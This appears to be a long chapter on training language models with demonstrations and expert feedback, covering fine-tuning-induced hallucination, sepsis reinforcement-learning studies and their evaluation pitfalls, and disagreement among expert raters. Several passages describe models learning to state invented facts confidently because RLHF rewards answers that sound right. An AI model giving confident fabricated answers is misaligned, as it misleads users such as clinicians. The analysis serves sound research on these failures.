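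Demonstrations also hold much more information than comparisons. If InstructGPT's 13,000 demonstrations averaged 100 words each, they came to about 8 megabytes of text, around a hundred times the 76-kilobyte maximum for its rankings. Text compresses well, so the real gap is smaller, but still large.

Further pretraining on specialist text applies the same formula to whole documents, such as textbooks and journal articles, rather than to answers to prompts, and it usually involves far more text. In a lecture, Linköping University (2024) put fine-tuning at 10,000 to 100,000 dialogues and pretraining at billions of words. Lambert credits pretraining with building a model's knowledge of the world. A large medical library may explain hundreds of times, in different words, that the kidneys clear a certain drug, while a set of demonstrations may mention it only once.

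### Schulman's argument

In a 2023 talk, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman argued that demonstrations can teach a model to make things up even when they are all correct. According to a summary by The Decoder, a technology news site, a model has a large store of linked facts after pretraining, and fine-tuning on a small dataset mostly teaches it how to use them. If a demonstration gives the genre of *Star Wars* as science fiction, and the model already has that fact, the model learns to answer with what it knows. If a demonstration names the spin-off film about Han Solo, and the model has never read about that film, it learns to produce a film title without knowing one. The people who write demonstrations can't easily avoid this, because they don't know which facts the model has.

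Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, describes two possible results of training a model on an expert's answer that relies on knowledge the model lacks. The model may memorise the answer, which is harmless but of little use for other questions, or it may learn a general habit of answering without knowledge.

Leo Gao (2021), in *Behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, had made a similar argument in terms of probabilities. An expert's answer x depends on some fact h that the expert knows and the model doesn't. The closest imitation the model can manage is

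P(x) = Σ_h P(x|h) · P(h)

which amounts to guessing h and then answering as if the guess were known to be true. Suppose a pharmacist always states firmly whether to reduce a dose, and 30% of the drugs in question need a reduction. A model that can't tell which drugs these are imitates the pharmacist best by recommending a reduction 30% of the time and the usual dose 70% of the time, always in the same firm tone. It is wrong on 42% of questions. It never says that it is unsure, because the pharmacist never had to.

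To discourage invented answers, Schulman proposed adding demonstrations that express uncertainty, then using reinforcement learning to teach the model when to express it. Goldberg suggests high scores for right answers, lower ones for abstaining and strongly negative ones for errors. With scores of 1, 0 and −3, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only if the model has more than a 75% chance of being right. But this approach depends on a scorer that recognises invented answers. Schulman conceded that raters may lack the information to check a statement and that RLHF rewards "what sounds right". If raters prefer a confident wrong answer to a correct one, reinforcement learning will strengthen the model's habit of inventing answers.

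Demonstrations are also only one source of the problem. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that pretraining provably encourages models to state falsehoods. It adds that later training makes this worse when it penalises "I don't know" as heavily as an error, because a guess then never scores lower than admitting ignorance and may score higher.

### Testing the argument

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested the argument on PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model. They used short factual questions, such as where a place is or who founded an organisation. To measure the model's existing knowledge, they asked it each question 170 times, using ten sets of worked examples. They counted as unknown the 36% of facts that the model never got right.

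Gekhman and colleagues then built fine-tuning datasets of equal size with different shares of facts the model did not know. They tested the model with questions about other facts, which it could answer only from its earlier knowledge, and used lower accuracy as a proxy for hallucination.

The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Its test accuracy usually peaked after five to ten passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. At that point the unknown examples were nearly harmless, and removing them hardly changed the result. After 50 passes the model had learned every example, and the unknown ones had done real damage. A simple line fitted the results well:

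accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 · K − 8.3 · U

K is the share of the dataset made up of known facts that the model has learned, and U is the share made up of unknown facts it has learned. Learning as many new facts as the whole dataset contains therefore lowers accuracy by about eight percentage points, and learning half that many lowers it by about four. When half the training facts were unknown, accuracy fell from 43.0% at the early stopping point to 38.8% after 50 passes through the data. When all of them were unknown, accuracy on facts the model had reliably known before fine-tuning fell from 95.6% to 55.8% between the same two points.

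Forgetting would lower this test score just as invention would, so these results alone don't confirm Schulman's explanation. Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the answers to unknown training questions with "I don't know". With the half-unknown dataset, the model answered 59% of questions at the early stopping point and got 61.8% of those right. Its accuracy on the questions it answered was the same after 50 passes. Counting all questions, right answers fell from 43% to 36%, but wrong ones fell from 57% to 22%. For drug doses, most clinicians would probably accept that trade. The experiment still doesn't separate invention from forgetting, because a model trained to say "I don't know" also has no new facts to memorise.

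Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2025) provide more direct support in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. They found that when a model can't answer a question, its reply resembles the ones paired with unfamiliar examples in training. If those were confident answers, the model also answers confidently.

### When a whole subject is new

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, found serious damage after three passes through the fine-tuning data. Few developers make 50 passes, so this result is more relevant to ordinary practice. They worked mainly with a model of 1.5 billion parameters and repeated key experiments on models of up to 32 billion.

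Dang and colleagues invented people and gave each a birth year, a death year, a university and a subject of study. They first taught a model about some of these people through further pretraining. They then fine-tuned it on questions about all four attributes, but for one attribute they used only people left out of that pretraining. On that attribute, the model's accuracy for people included in the pretraining fell by more than half. Accuracy on the other attributes and on real-world questions also fell, but by less.

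The overall share of new facts mattered less than whether any known facts of the same kind remained. When Dang and colleagues mixed new people with known ones for an attribute, accuracy declined slowly until the new people dominated. When they left out the known people, even a small number of new ones did severe harm. Demonstrations on a narrow specialty, such as a few hundred expert answers about a disease the model has never read about, could therefore do damage even if they made up 1% of the fine-tuning data. Adding a small number of known facts late in training removed much of the harm, which is an easy precaution if developers can tell what the model knows.

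Dang and colleagues link the errors to attention, the mechanism by which a language model weighs the parts of its input. After training on new facts, the model gave less weight to the person's name and relied more on the surrounding words. In the dosing case, the model would respond to the general form of the question and give too little weight to the drug the clinician named.

The known people in the experiment were as fictional as the new ones, but the model could answer questions about the known people because it had read about them in further pretraining. This fits the view that specialist facts are better taught at that stage, although the experiment did not use equal amounts of text in the two stages.

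### Is fine-tuning only about style?

The strongest version of that view is the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2023. It holds that a model gets nearly all its knowledge and abilities from pretraining, and that fine-tuning teaches it a style and format for talking to users. Their evidence was LIMA, a competitive assistant they made by fine-tuning a model on only 1,000 good examples.

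Gekhman and colleagues agree that most knowledge comes from pretraining, but their results count against the claim about style. When they fine-tuned the model only on facts it always got right, it scored 40.5% on the full test. When they used facts it got right only some of the time, it scored 43.6%, and its accuracy on other facts of this kind was 69.9% instead of 60.1%. Both datasets had the same question-and-answer format and were six times the size of LIMA's, so style can't explain the difference. Fine-tuning had made the model better at retrieving facts it knew unreliably.

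The mathematics results support the same conclusion. In Yue and colleagues' experiments, a model trained on a stronger model's worked solutions beat its starting model however many tries both were given, which a change of format would hardly explain. Demonstrations may teach a problem-solving method more easily than a list of unrelated facts, since one method applies to many problems.

### A clinical model and its training mix

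Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues (2026), in *MeditronFO*, fine-tuned six general models for medicine and published all 533,888 training examples. Four clinicians helped write the instructions for generating new questions, but a language model, gpt-oss-120b, wrote every answer. The examples are therefore demonstrations by a stronger model, not by doctors. The largest model, Apertus-70B, improved from 50.6% to 55.9% on average across four multiple-choice medical tests. To see where the gain came from, the team retrained it with one source removed at a time:

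| Source of questions | Examples | Change in average when removed |
|---|---|---|
| Public medical question sets | 195,538 | −3.4 points |
| New questions modelled on those sets | 184,540 | −1.0 |
| 14,192 clinical guidelines | 129,767 | −0.7 |
| New patient cases modelled on clinicians' trick cases | 24,043 | −0.2 |

The guidelines were the team's best source of written medical knowledge, but removing them changed scores only about as much as repeating the same training run did. The public question sets mattered most, and three of the four tests come from the same collections, though the team removed overlapping questions. On MedXpertQA, the one test from outside the training mix, every fine-tuned version scored between 16.0% and 18.0%, up from 13.0% before fine-tuning. No single source accounts for this improvement on unfamiliar questions, and part of the larger gain on the other tests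 may come from practice at a type of exam.

Apertus-70B's score on HealthBench, which grades open-ended answers against rubrics written by physicians, rose from 39.4% to 49.3%. Its answers also became much longer, and adjusting for length cut the gain from 10 points to under five. Its score on an instruction-following test fell from 63.4% to 42.9%.

Gemma-3-27B started with a higher medical score and gained only 0.6 points on the multiple-choice tests. It still had plenty to learn, since MedGemma, Google's medical model built on the same Gemma, scores 7.3 points above it. Google has not published MedGemma's training data, and Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues trained Gemma more gently than their other models, so it is unclear whether better data or heavier training made the difference. Some other medical models, such as BioMistral, go through further pretraining on biomedical text before fine-tuning.

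The team also discarded any multiple-choice question for which gpt-oss-120b failed to reach the recorded answer in eight tries. This removed 8.4% of the questions with human labels, and for most of them the model gave the same alternative answer all eight times. Some of those labels were probably wrong. Others must have reflected medical knowledge that gpt-oss-120b lacks, and the filter removed those too. A model's demonstrations can't supply knowledge it lacks, and filtering questions against its own answers makes the missing knowledge harder to detect.

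### Choosing demonstrations by what the model gets wrong

Developers can also choose examples based on where a model fails. Kim, Kim and Hwang tried this in *Learn from Weaknesses* (May 2026) with agents that operate ordinary software from screenshots. A small agent (8 billion parameters) and a stronger one (32 billion) attempted the same tasks. The researchers kept the tasks that only the stronger agent completed, had another model summarise the small agent's mistakes, and generated new tasks aimed at those mistakes. After five rounds, they had 22 to 52 recorded task runs for each of four programs, including a spreadsheet and a code editor.

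| Training of the small agent | Average success, four programs |
|---|---|
| No further training | 40.7% |
| All available human-validated examples | 47.9% |
| Targeted examples, ordinary supervised fine-tuning | 45.5% |
| Targeted examples, ordinary DPO | 45.6% |
| Targeted examples, Kim and colleagues' method | 55.2% |

With ordinary training, the targeted examples did slightly worse than the full set of human-validated ones. Leaving the small agent's written reasoning out of supervised fine-tuning raised their result to 48.9%, just above the full set's, and Kim and colleagues' full method raised it much further. At each step where the two agents acted differently, this method treated the stronger agent's action as the preferred answer and the small agent's as the rejected one, so each training pair was both a demonstration and a comparison. It then applied a form of DPO to the actions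 only, not to the small agent's written reasoning.

Once the method was in place, agents did better when they trained on examples chosen for their own mistakes. The small agent's success rate was about 51% with examples chosen for a different agent's mistakes, compared with 55% with examples chosen for its own. The difference was larger for the other agent, which reached 41% with examples chosen for its own mistakes, 33% with examples chosen for the small agent's, and 32% with no training.

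A hospital could do something similar by asking a pharmacist to answer only the questions a model gets wrong, and a few dozen answers might be enough. But somebody has to notice the failures first. Kim and colleagues had a stronger agent that could already do the tasks and a model that could judge the result from the screen. A reviewer who finds answer B to the dosing question convincing won't send that question to the pharmacist.

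### What demonstrations add to comparisons, and what they miss

An expert demonstration can state the fact that decides a case, and it can make the right answer likely enough for reinforcement learning to reinforce. Demonstrations can be valuable even if they don't make the model reliable on their own. At β = 0.1, if demonstrations raise the right answer's starting probability from one in a million to one in 1,000, the highest probability that reinforcement learning can reach increases from about 2% to 96%.

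Comparisons correct mistakes better than demonstrations do. Goldberg points out that demonstrations give only positive feedback, so a careless teacher can mislead a learner by leaving out important examples. A learner that tries its own answers can find out that they are wrong. A single comparison by a competent rater can show a model that a particular dosing answer is dangerous, which a hundred correct demonstrations would not.

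Expert demonstrations don't cover knowledge that the expert uses but doesn't write down. Suppose a pharmacist halves the dose for one patient because of poor kidney function and for another because of a second drug, and writes only the dose each time. A model trained on these two answers can't learn from them which reason applies to a third patient. Writing out the reasons helps, but only for those the pharmacist is aware of.

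Demonstrations also show only the course the expert took. A model that makes an early mistake can end up in a situation the expert would never have been in, with no example of how to recover. Kim and colleagues note that such errors accumulate over long tasks.

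## Decisions with many steps and late outcomes

The dosing question needs a single answer, but a patient with a severe infection may need a new decision every few hours for several days, and each decision changes the next one. Fluid given on the first day can raise blood pressure but later collect in the lungs, which limits how much more the doctors can give. The doctors may not know for weeks whether the patient will survive. The chart leaves out things they acted on, such as how the patient looked. A long lawsuit is similar, because early filings limit later arguments and the verdict may come years afterwards.

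### How coverage shrinks with length

A correct 20-step plan can be as rare in doctors' records as in a model's samples. If doctors take the best action half the time at each step, independently of their earlier choices, only about one record in a million contains all 20 best actions. If they take the best action 90% of the time, only 12% of records contain all 20.

Good single steps are much more common in the records. If doctors are right half the time, about 5,000 of every 10,000 records show the best action at any given step. A learner could combine good steps from different records if it can work out which steps were good.

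Coverage of single steps has its own version of the concentrability coefficient:

C_step = max over h, s and a of d_h^π(s, a) / d_h^μ(s, a)

Here d_h^π(s, a) is the probability that, under the target policy π, a patient is in state s at step h and receives treatment a. The denominator is the same probability under recorded practice, μ. In the example, if every patient passes through the same states whatever the doctors do, C_step is 2, while the ratio for whole sequences is about a million.

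C_step stays small only if patients can reach the same state through different sequences of treatments. If the state includes every earlier treatment, only patients who received the best action at all 19 previous steps reach the last state on the best path, and the ratio is a million again. A language model bases each word on all the text so far, so strictly every history is a separate state. The model therefore benefits from step-by-step coverage only if it treats medically similar histories as similar.

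### When covering each step is enough

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, work out when a learner can manage with step-by-step coverage and one label per record. In their main setting, each of H steps has a hidden reward between 0 and 1, and the label equals the sum of those rewards on average. Their method looks for step rewards that add up to the labels, then chooses a policy pessimistically. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the policy falls short of the best one by at most about

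H² · √(C_step / n)

where n is the number of records. The ratio for whole sequences doesn't appear. If C_step and the acceptable shortfall stay the same, going from 10 steps to 20 requires about 16 times as many records. A learner that had to find the whole best sequence in the data would need about 1,000 times as many if doctors were right half the time.

Having only one label per record still increases the amount of data needed. The number of records grows with H⁴, where H is the number of steps, whereas the known minimum for data with a reward at every step grows with H³. For 20 steps, that means about 20 times as many records, constants aside. Ren and Xie prove that no method can avoid this extra factor. Their proof uses a task with two actions and one state per step, so the extra factor comes from compressing many rewards into one number, not from poor coverage.

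Comparisons between whole records give a similar guarantee under the Bradley–Terry model, but with extra constant factors that depend on how raters' choices relate to the scores. These factors may be large for long plans. In Zhan and colleagues' bound, the factor κ would be about 500 million if plans' scores ranged over 20 points, because when one plan is obviously better, a rater's choice gives little information about how much better it is.

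The guarantee also requires that the state contain everything that affects what happens next, and that the model can represent the true step rewards and the long-term values they produce. The labels must be right on average, so the guarantee does not hold if most raters make the same mistake.

Finally, the goal must be a sum or behave enough like one. Suppose an appeal succeeds only if the lawyers meet all 20 of its requirements. If they usually miss at least one, nearly every record is labeled "failed", which doesn't show which requirements they missed. Ren and Xie prove that for goals of this kind, any learner may need a number of records that doubles with each step. With 20 steps, their bound requires at least 262,000 records to bring the expected shortfall below one eighth, even when C_step is at most 2. Professional work often mixes both kinds of goal. For example, a patient can survive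 several slightly wrong fluid doses but not one tenfold overdose.

### One verdict for a whole plan

If one treatment decision raises survival from 80% to 81%, and doctors make it by tossing a coin so that nothing else differs between the two groups, it would take about 25,600 records just to distinguish the effect from zero. A 20-step plan contains 20 such decisions, and each may depend on the patient's condition at the time.

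A rater's overall judgement involves less luck but gives just as little detail. If two plans differ in ten places and the rater prefers one, that choice doesn't show which differences mattered. GRPO, the training algorithm described earlier, normally applies the same weight to every token of an answer. If a rater rejects a plan with 19 good steps and one dangerous step, training makes all 20 less likely. The good steps can become likely again if they also appear in plans that raters accept, but this takes many plans.

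*Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difficulty when the label is a patient's survival. Training has to spread credit for that outcome over every decision and each of its tokens. If a hospital stay involves 18 decisions of eight tokens each, one late result has to guide 144 token choices.

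### A good plan can end badly

Raters in RLHF judge a plan before anyone carries it out, so they are predicting how well it will work. In medicine, the result also depends on the patient and on luck. Suppose 85% of patients survive under one treatment plan and 80% under another. If we pick one patient at random from each group, only the patient on the better plan survives in 17% of pairs, and only the patient on the worse plan survives in 12%. In the other 71%, both live or both die. Someone who judged the plans by one such pair would therefore choose the worse plan in 41% of the cases where only one patient survived.

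This kind of error averages out with enough patients and a fair comparison, but raters' shared mistakes don't. Even so, outcomes can't simply replace judgement. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) notes that in intensive care, treatments strongly influence outcomes on average, but their influence on an individual patient is largely unknowable. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, a study of doctors' reasoning, adds that a doctor can't always know at the time which decision is empirically better. A competent rater can therefore approve a plan that later trials show to be worse, and can be right to approve a plan even if the patient then dies.

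### The AI Clinician

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's response to infection. Doctors keep patients' blood pressure up with intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that narrow the blood vessels), but they disagree about how much of each to use. In 2018, *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, by Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, described the AI Clinician, a system that learned a dosing policy from hospital records and patients' survival. It shows how hard a long task remains even when the final outcome is known, though it is not an example of RLHF because it had no raters and was not a language model.

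The training data came from 17,083 admissions to intensive care at a Boston hospital. The researchers divided up to 72 hours of each patient's stay into four-hour steps and recorded 48 variables, such as blood pressure and laboratory results. They grouped similar measurements into 750 patient states. At each step, the system chose one of five levels of fluid and one of five levels of vasopressor, giving 25 possible actions. It received a reward of +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not, with no intermediate rewards. The researchers used the records to estimate how often each action led from one state to another, and then computed the policy with the highest expected reward.

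The researchers built 500 versions of the AI Clinician, chose the one with the best cautious estimate of its value, and tested it on the records of 79,073 admissions to 128 other hospitals. The outcome was survival to discharge. On average, the AI Clinician recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors had given. Doctors had given vasopressors 17% of the time, and it would have given them 30% of the time. Its estimated value was 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors. Mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to its recommendations.

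An estimate of 84.5 implies a death rate below 8%, compared with the real rate of 16.4% in these hospitals. Halving sepsis deaths by adjusting two treatments would be extraordinary, especially since, as Komorowski and colleagues note, attempts to find new treatments had failed for 10 to 15 years. The AI Clinician treated no patients in this study, so researchers had to infer the estimate entirely from records of other treatments.

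### Why the estimate may be wrong

Some of the strongest reasons for doubt came from a group that included three of the AI Clinician's five creators. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) trained similar systems on 19,275 sepsis patients from the same database. The learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients receive aggressive treatment and many die, so that treatment is associated with death in the records. The records contain almost no evidence about leaving these patients untreated, and the algorithm estimated that this rarely tried option might be better.

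The AI Clinician limited this problem by allowing only actions that doctors had taken fairly often and by discarding state transitions seen fewer than five times. Five cases is still very few. If a treatment kills half the patients who receive it, the first five will all survive about 3% of the time. An algorithm that searches hundreds of states for the best-looking action will tend to find such lucky results.

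Unrecorded facts can mislead the algorithm even when the records contain many examples of every action. Suppose half the patients in one recorded state look much worse at the bedside, but the records don't show this. A treatment lowers mortality from 50% to 40% in the patients who look worse and from 10% to 5% in the others. Doctors treat 90% of the patients who look worse and 10% of the others. Mortality is then 36.5% among treated patients and 14% among untreated ones, although the treatment helps both groups. Adding more records of the same kind would not correct this. Gottesman and colleagues point out that no statistical test can show that a dataset includes every such confounder, so researchers have to ask clinicians what is missing.

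Researchers also have trouble checking a policy that nobody has used. The usual method, off-policy evaluation, gives more weight to records that resemble what the new policy would have done. The basic weight for a record is

w = Π_t π_e(a_t|s_t) / π_b(a_t|s_t)

where π_e is the new policy, π_b is the doctors' policy, and the product runs over all steps. If the new policy always picks one action, a single disagreement makes the weight zero. With doctors who agree half the time, only one record in 8,192 survives 13 steps. In the test by Gottesman and colleagues, an average of just 25 of 3,855 patients had any weight. Those 25 had stayed for 3.7 steps on average, compared with 13 for all patients, so they were also unusual.

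One version of this method rated a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors above every other policy, including the doctors'. The only records that match "never treat" belong to patients who didn't need treatment, and most of them live. Another version rated the learned policy above the doctors', but the result was too uncertain for a firm conclusion. The AI Clinician's evaluation avoided zero weights by letting the policy choose other actions 1% of the time. This keeps every record in the calculation, but a record where the policy and the doctors disagree even once still counts for very little.

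The finding that patients did best when their doses matched the recommendations is no more reliable. Gottesman and colleagues drew the same graph for their learned policy, for random doses and for no treatment. In every case, mortality was lowest when the doses given were close to those recommended, and for vasopressors the three curves were indistinguishable. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, so any policy that mostly recommends small doses produces this pattern.

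Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, noticed the same warning sign in the original AI Clinician paper, where a policy of giving neither drug scored higher than the doctors in most of the 500 versions. When they tried to reproduce the system, their copy recommended no treatment for one patient during hours when blood pressure was often below the usual target. This result is weaker evidence than the scores, because they didn't have the original code and used sicker patients and one-hour steps.

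Jeter and colleagues blame part of the problem on the late reward. Vasopressors act almost at once, but the system was rewarded only for survival months later, not for restoring blood pressure. The AI Clinician's creators regarded this as a strength because it keeps the system from optimizing for short-term targets. Rewards at each step make credit assignment much easier, but Gottesman and colleagues warn that reaching a blood-pressure target may not correlate strongly with survival.

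### Later sepsis studies

A larger study, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), used reinforcement learning on records of 14,453 patients from 232 hospitals to learn when doctors should add vasopressin for patients already receiving another vasopressor. Narrowing the choice to one drug makes matching records easier to find. According to a summary by Lesnick, the model would have given vasopressin to 87% of patients, while doctors gave it to 31%. When doctors' decisions agreed with the model, the odds of death in hospital were 19% lower after statistical adjustment.

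That comparison depends on adjusting for the right differences between patients, so a difference missing from the records could still affect the result. In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, the critical care specialist Natalie Achamallah cautions that the study doesn't show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do. A trial that randomly assigned patients to the model's rule would be a much stronger test. *From Protocols to Phenotypes*, a September 2026 review, finds that most AI models for intensive care are still in development or validation, with limited use in prospective studies.

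The AI Clinician's first author now also questions the use of death as the outcome label. In *Improving sepsis care with Artificial Intelligence*, Komorowski, Rincon and colleagues (2026) argue that sepsis is sometimes part of the natural end of life, and that counting every death as a treatment failure pushes models towards more aggressive care. Doctors' earlier decisions also affect the outcomes. If doctors stop treatment because they conclude that a patient is dying, the death seems to confirm their prediction, even if the patient could have survived with treatment.

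### What carries over to RLHF

RLHF avoids the problem of sicker patients receiving different treatment. The policy writes both answers to the same prompt, so an unrecorded fact about the patient can't influence which answer that patient gets. Developers can also collect judgements of an unusual treatment plan without giving it to anyone, but those judgements are only predictions.

The other problems also apply to plans with many steps. Over-optimisation can favour a rarely seen plan, just as the sepsis algorithms favoured rare treatments. A longer plan also has more steps at which it can differ from the plans that raters compared. Anything the doctor saw but didn't put in the prompt is unavailable to both the model and the rater.

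### Language models and sepsis treatment

Two studies from 2026 use language models for this task, and one uses a method close to RLHF. In *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026) had a language model read hospital discharge summaries and score each patient's course from 1 to 5. They turned the scores into comparisons and fitted a Bradley–Terry model in which a course's total reward is the sum of its step rewards, the structure that Ren and Xie analyse. They then used those rewards to train a small dosing network, not a language model, on data from 25,370 intensive-care stays. In retrospective tests, the network's policy was associated with more days free of organ support and faster recovery from shock than policies trained on standard rewards, with similar mortality.

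These scores mix the quality of the clinicians' decisions with what happened to the patient. The language model had access to each case's outcome, and its instructions reserved scores of 1 and 2 for patients who died. A sound plan therefore ranked below a poor one if the first patient died through bad luck and the second survived. The treatment records also covered 72 hours at most, while the summaries described the whole hospital stay, so events a week later could change the credit for fluids given on the first day.

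Pei and colleagues gave the dosing decision to a language model but kept outcomes out of its training. They trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, to imitate doctors' choices among the same kind of 25 actions. A separate numerical model, trained on survival, then picked from eight of its suggestions at each step. On a scale where survival counts as +1 and death as −1, with a small discount for delay, the estimated values for 500 test patients were:

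| Policy | Estimated value | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B without further training | +0.181 | −0.281 to +1.013 |
| Trained to imitate doctors | −0.108 | −0.367 to +1.411 |
| Imitation plus selection by estimated survival | +0.881 | +0.762 to +0.968 |
| Doctors | +0.667 | +0.644 to +0.691 |

The full system beat the doctors by 0.214, with an interval of 0.091 to 0.300. But the interval for imitation alone extends past +1, which no policy can reach, and a second estimation method put imitation's value close to the doctors'. Off-policy evaluation is still unreliable when a policy departs from recorded practice, and Pei and colleagues acknowledge that few records carry much weight for any such policy.

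The gain came from selection by estimated survival, which improved both the language model and a purely numerical imitator that had scored about the same before selection. A larger untrained model, Qwen3-14B, scored +0.665, almost the same as the doctors, so the 4-billion-parameter model's poor starting score doesn't show how well larger models handle sepsis. The team also applied the smaller system to 571 patients at a Beijing hospital, refitting the numerical parts to local data and letting it choose only vasopressor doses. Its lead over the doctors shrank to 0.058, with an interval from −0.043 to +0.172, so it may have been no better than the doctors there.

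## What changes when the raters are experts

Developers can hire experts to judge answers that their current raters can't, such as answers to dosing questions. OpenAI didn't require the contractors who trained InstructGPT to have medical or legal knowledge, but by 2026 the largest AI developers were paying tens of thousands of professionals for their judgement.

### The market for expert raters

Much of the hiring goes through intermediaries. Mercor, a San Francisco company founded in 2023, recruits lawyers, doctors, financial consultants, cooks and osteopaths, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026). Its clients include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Non-disclosure agreements cover the work, so outsiders learn little about how anyone checks its quality.

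Advertised pay for experts is high. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), citing Bloomberg, lists rates of up to $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, $170 for specialists in condensed matter physics and up to $120 for software engineers. Experts now make up 30% of participants on Prolific, a British data work platform. Malone's *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* (2026) describes platforms recruiting specialists at $100 an hour or more.

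Mercor pays its 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day in total, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). That averages about $133 each, or 80 minutes' work at $100 an hour, so most must work part-time or earn less than the advertised rates. The company took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from developers of large AI models, and pays roughly two-thirds of its revenue to contractors. Those figures come from a financial document obtained by The Information and summarised by 茄子 (2026) in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*.

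We can use these numbers to estimate what 10,000 expert judgements cost. Suppose a careful comparison of two specialist answers takes 15 minutes, and experts receive two-thirds of what the developer pays:

| Work, 10,000 items | Hourly rate | Paid to experts | Cost to developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison, 15 minutes | $100 | $250,000 | $375,000 |
| Comparison, 15 minutes | $400 | $1 million | $1.5 million |
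| Prompt, ideal answer and checklist, 4 hours | $100 | $4 million | $6 million |

The four hours in the last row are a guess based on 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese feature about Mercor's contractors. It describes several hundred people writing sample questions, ideal answers and detailed lists of criteria, and spending several hours on each task. Having three experts judge every item would triple the figures.

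The cost in the first row is less than 0.1% of Mercor's half-year revenue, so money is unlikely to stop a leading developer from collecting 10,000 expert comparisons. Rare specialties are harder because they may have only a few dozen experts. Expert comparisons can also be good value. If most non-specialists wrongly believe that the usual dose is safe, one pharmacist who is right 90% of the time is more useful than any number of non-specialists.

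That calculation assumes there is a right answer that pharmacists would mostly agree on. In some fields, competent experts disagree about whether the same answer is good.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, tested how much experts agree about mental health advice from language models. The team wrote 90 prompts in the voice of people with symptoms such as suicidal thoughts, delusions or compulsive behaviour, varying how severe the symptoms were and how directly the person described them. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered all 90, giving 360 answers.

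Three certified psychiatrists rated every answer without knowing which model had written it. They scored eight qualities from 1 to 5, including the severity and likelihood of harm, correctness, empathy, and "boundaries" (how clearly the answer stated the limits of what an AI can do). They produced 1,080 annotations, one per psychiatrist per answer, for a total of 8,640 scores. Before they started, they spent 90 minutes together reviewing the scales, rating practice examples and discussing their differences.

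Jafari and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers:

ICC = V_answers / (V_answers + V_raters + V_rest)

V_answers is the variance between answers. V_raters is the variance between raters in overall strictness. V_rest covers everything else, such as slips and one rater's dislike of one answer. The coefficient is 1 if the raters agree on every answer's score and the scores differ between answers. It is near 0 if knowing which answer was scored barely helps you predict the score. By a common convention, values below 0.40 are poor and values of 0.75 or more are excellent.

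The psychiatrists' agreement coefficients ranged from 0.087 for boundaries to 0.295 for active listening, with 0.186 for severity of harm and 0.204 for correctness. Across all eight qualities, the coefficient was 0.269, so about 73% of the variation in scores came from something other than the answers.

A second measure, Krippendorff's alpha, compares the raters' actual disagreement with the disagreement expected if the same scores were shuffled at random. For boundaries it was −0.203, which is worse than chance. This can happen when raters use different parts of the scale. If one rater always gives 2 and another always gives 4, they disagree on every answer, whereas shuffled scores would match about half the time. The actual scores were close to this pattern. One psychiatrist, Rater C, gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 answers, including 163 of the 170 that Rater A scored 4.

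Raters also disagreed more on dangerous topics. Jafari and colleagues measured disagreement as the average distance of the three scores from their mean, so scores of 3, 4 and 4 give 0.44, and scores of 3, 4 and 5 give 0.67. Disagreement averaged 0.598 for answers that risked supporting suicidal thoughts and 0.566 for self-harm, compared with 0.461 for answers about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Jafari and colleagues call suicide and self-harm the worst categories, but disagreement was slightly higher, at 0.602, for answers that risked reinforcing hallucinations. The gap between suicide and ADHD is 0.137 points, with a 95% interval of 0.024 to 0.256, so it is probably real but small for a five-point scale.

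### Why the psychiatrists disagreed

In interviews after the rating, each psychiatrist described a consistent way of judging. Expert A asked first whether an answer could hurt someone, and generally passed answers that avoided active harm. Expert B cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, and considered a safe but cold answer a failure because the reader might close the chat. Expert C emphasised culture and circumstances. Since a model can't identify its reader, C wanted it to state explicitly that it was an AI and not a professional, and marked down answers that lacked this statement.

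Experts A and C scored boundaries differently because they applied different standards. Expert A was satisfied if an answer didn't pose as therapy and suggested professional help, while Expert C required an explicit reminder, which few answers contained. Neither had misread the instructions. Their scores differed by an average of 1.69 points on boundaries and 1.24 on empathy.

Expert B said, "There's no blood test for a good response," and Jafari and colleagues doubt that more discussion would have helped. They argue that experts who talk until they agree may be conforming, and that one of these experts would have had to give up a defensible view of the job.

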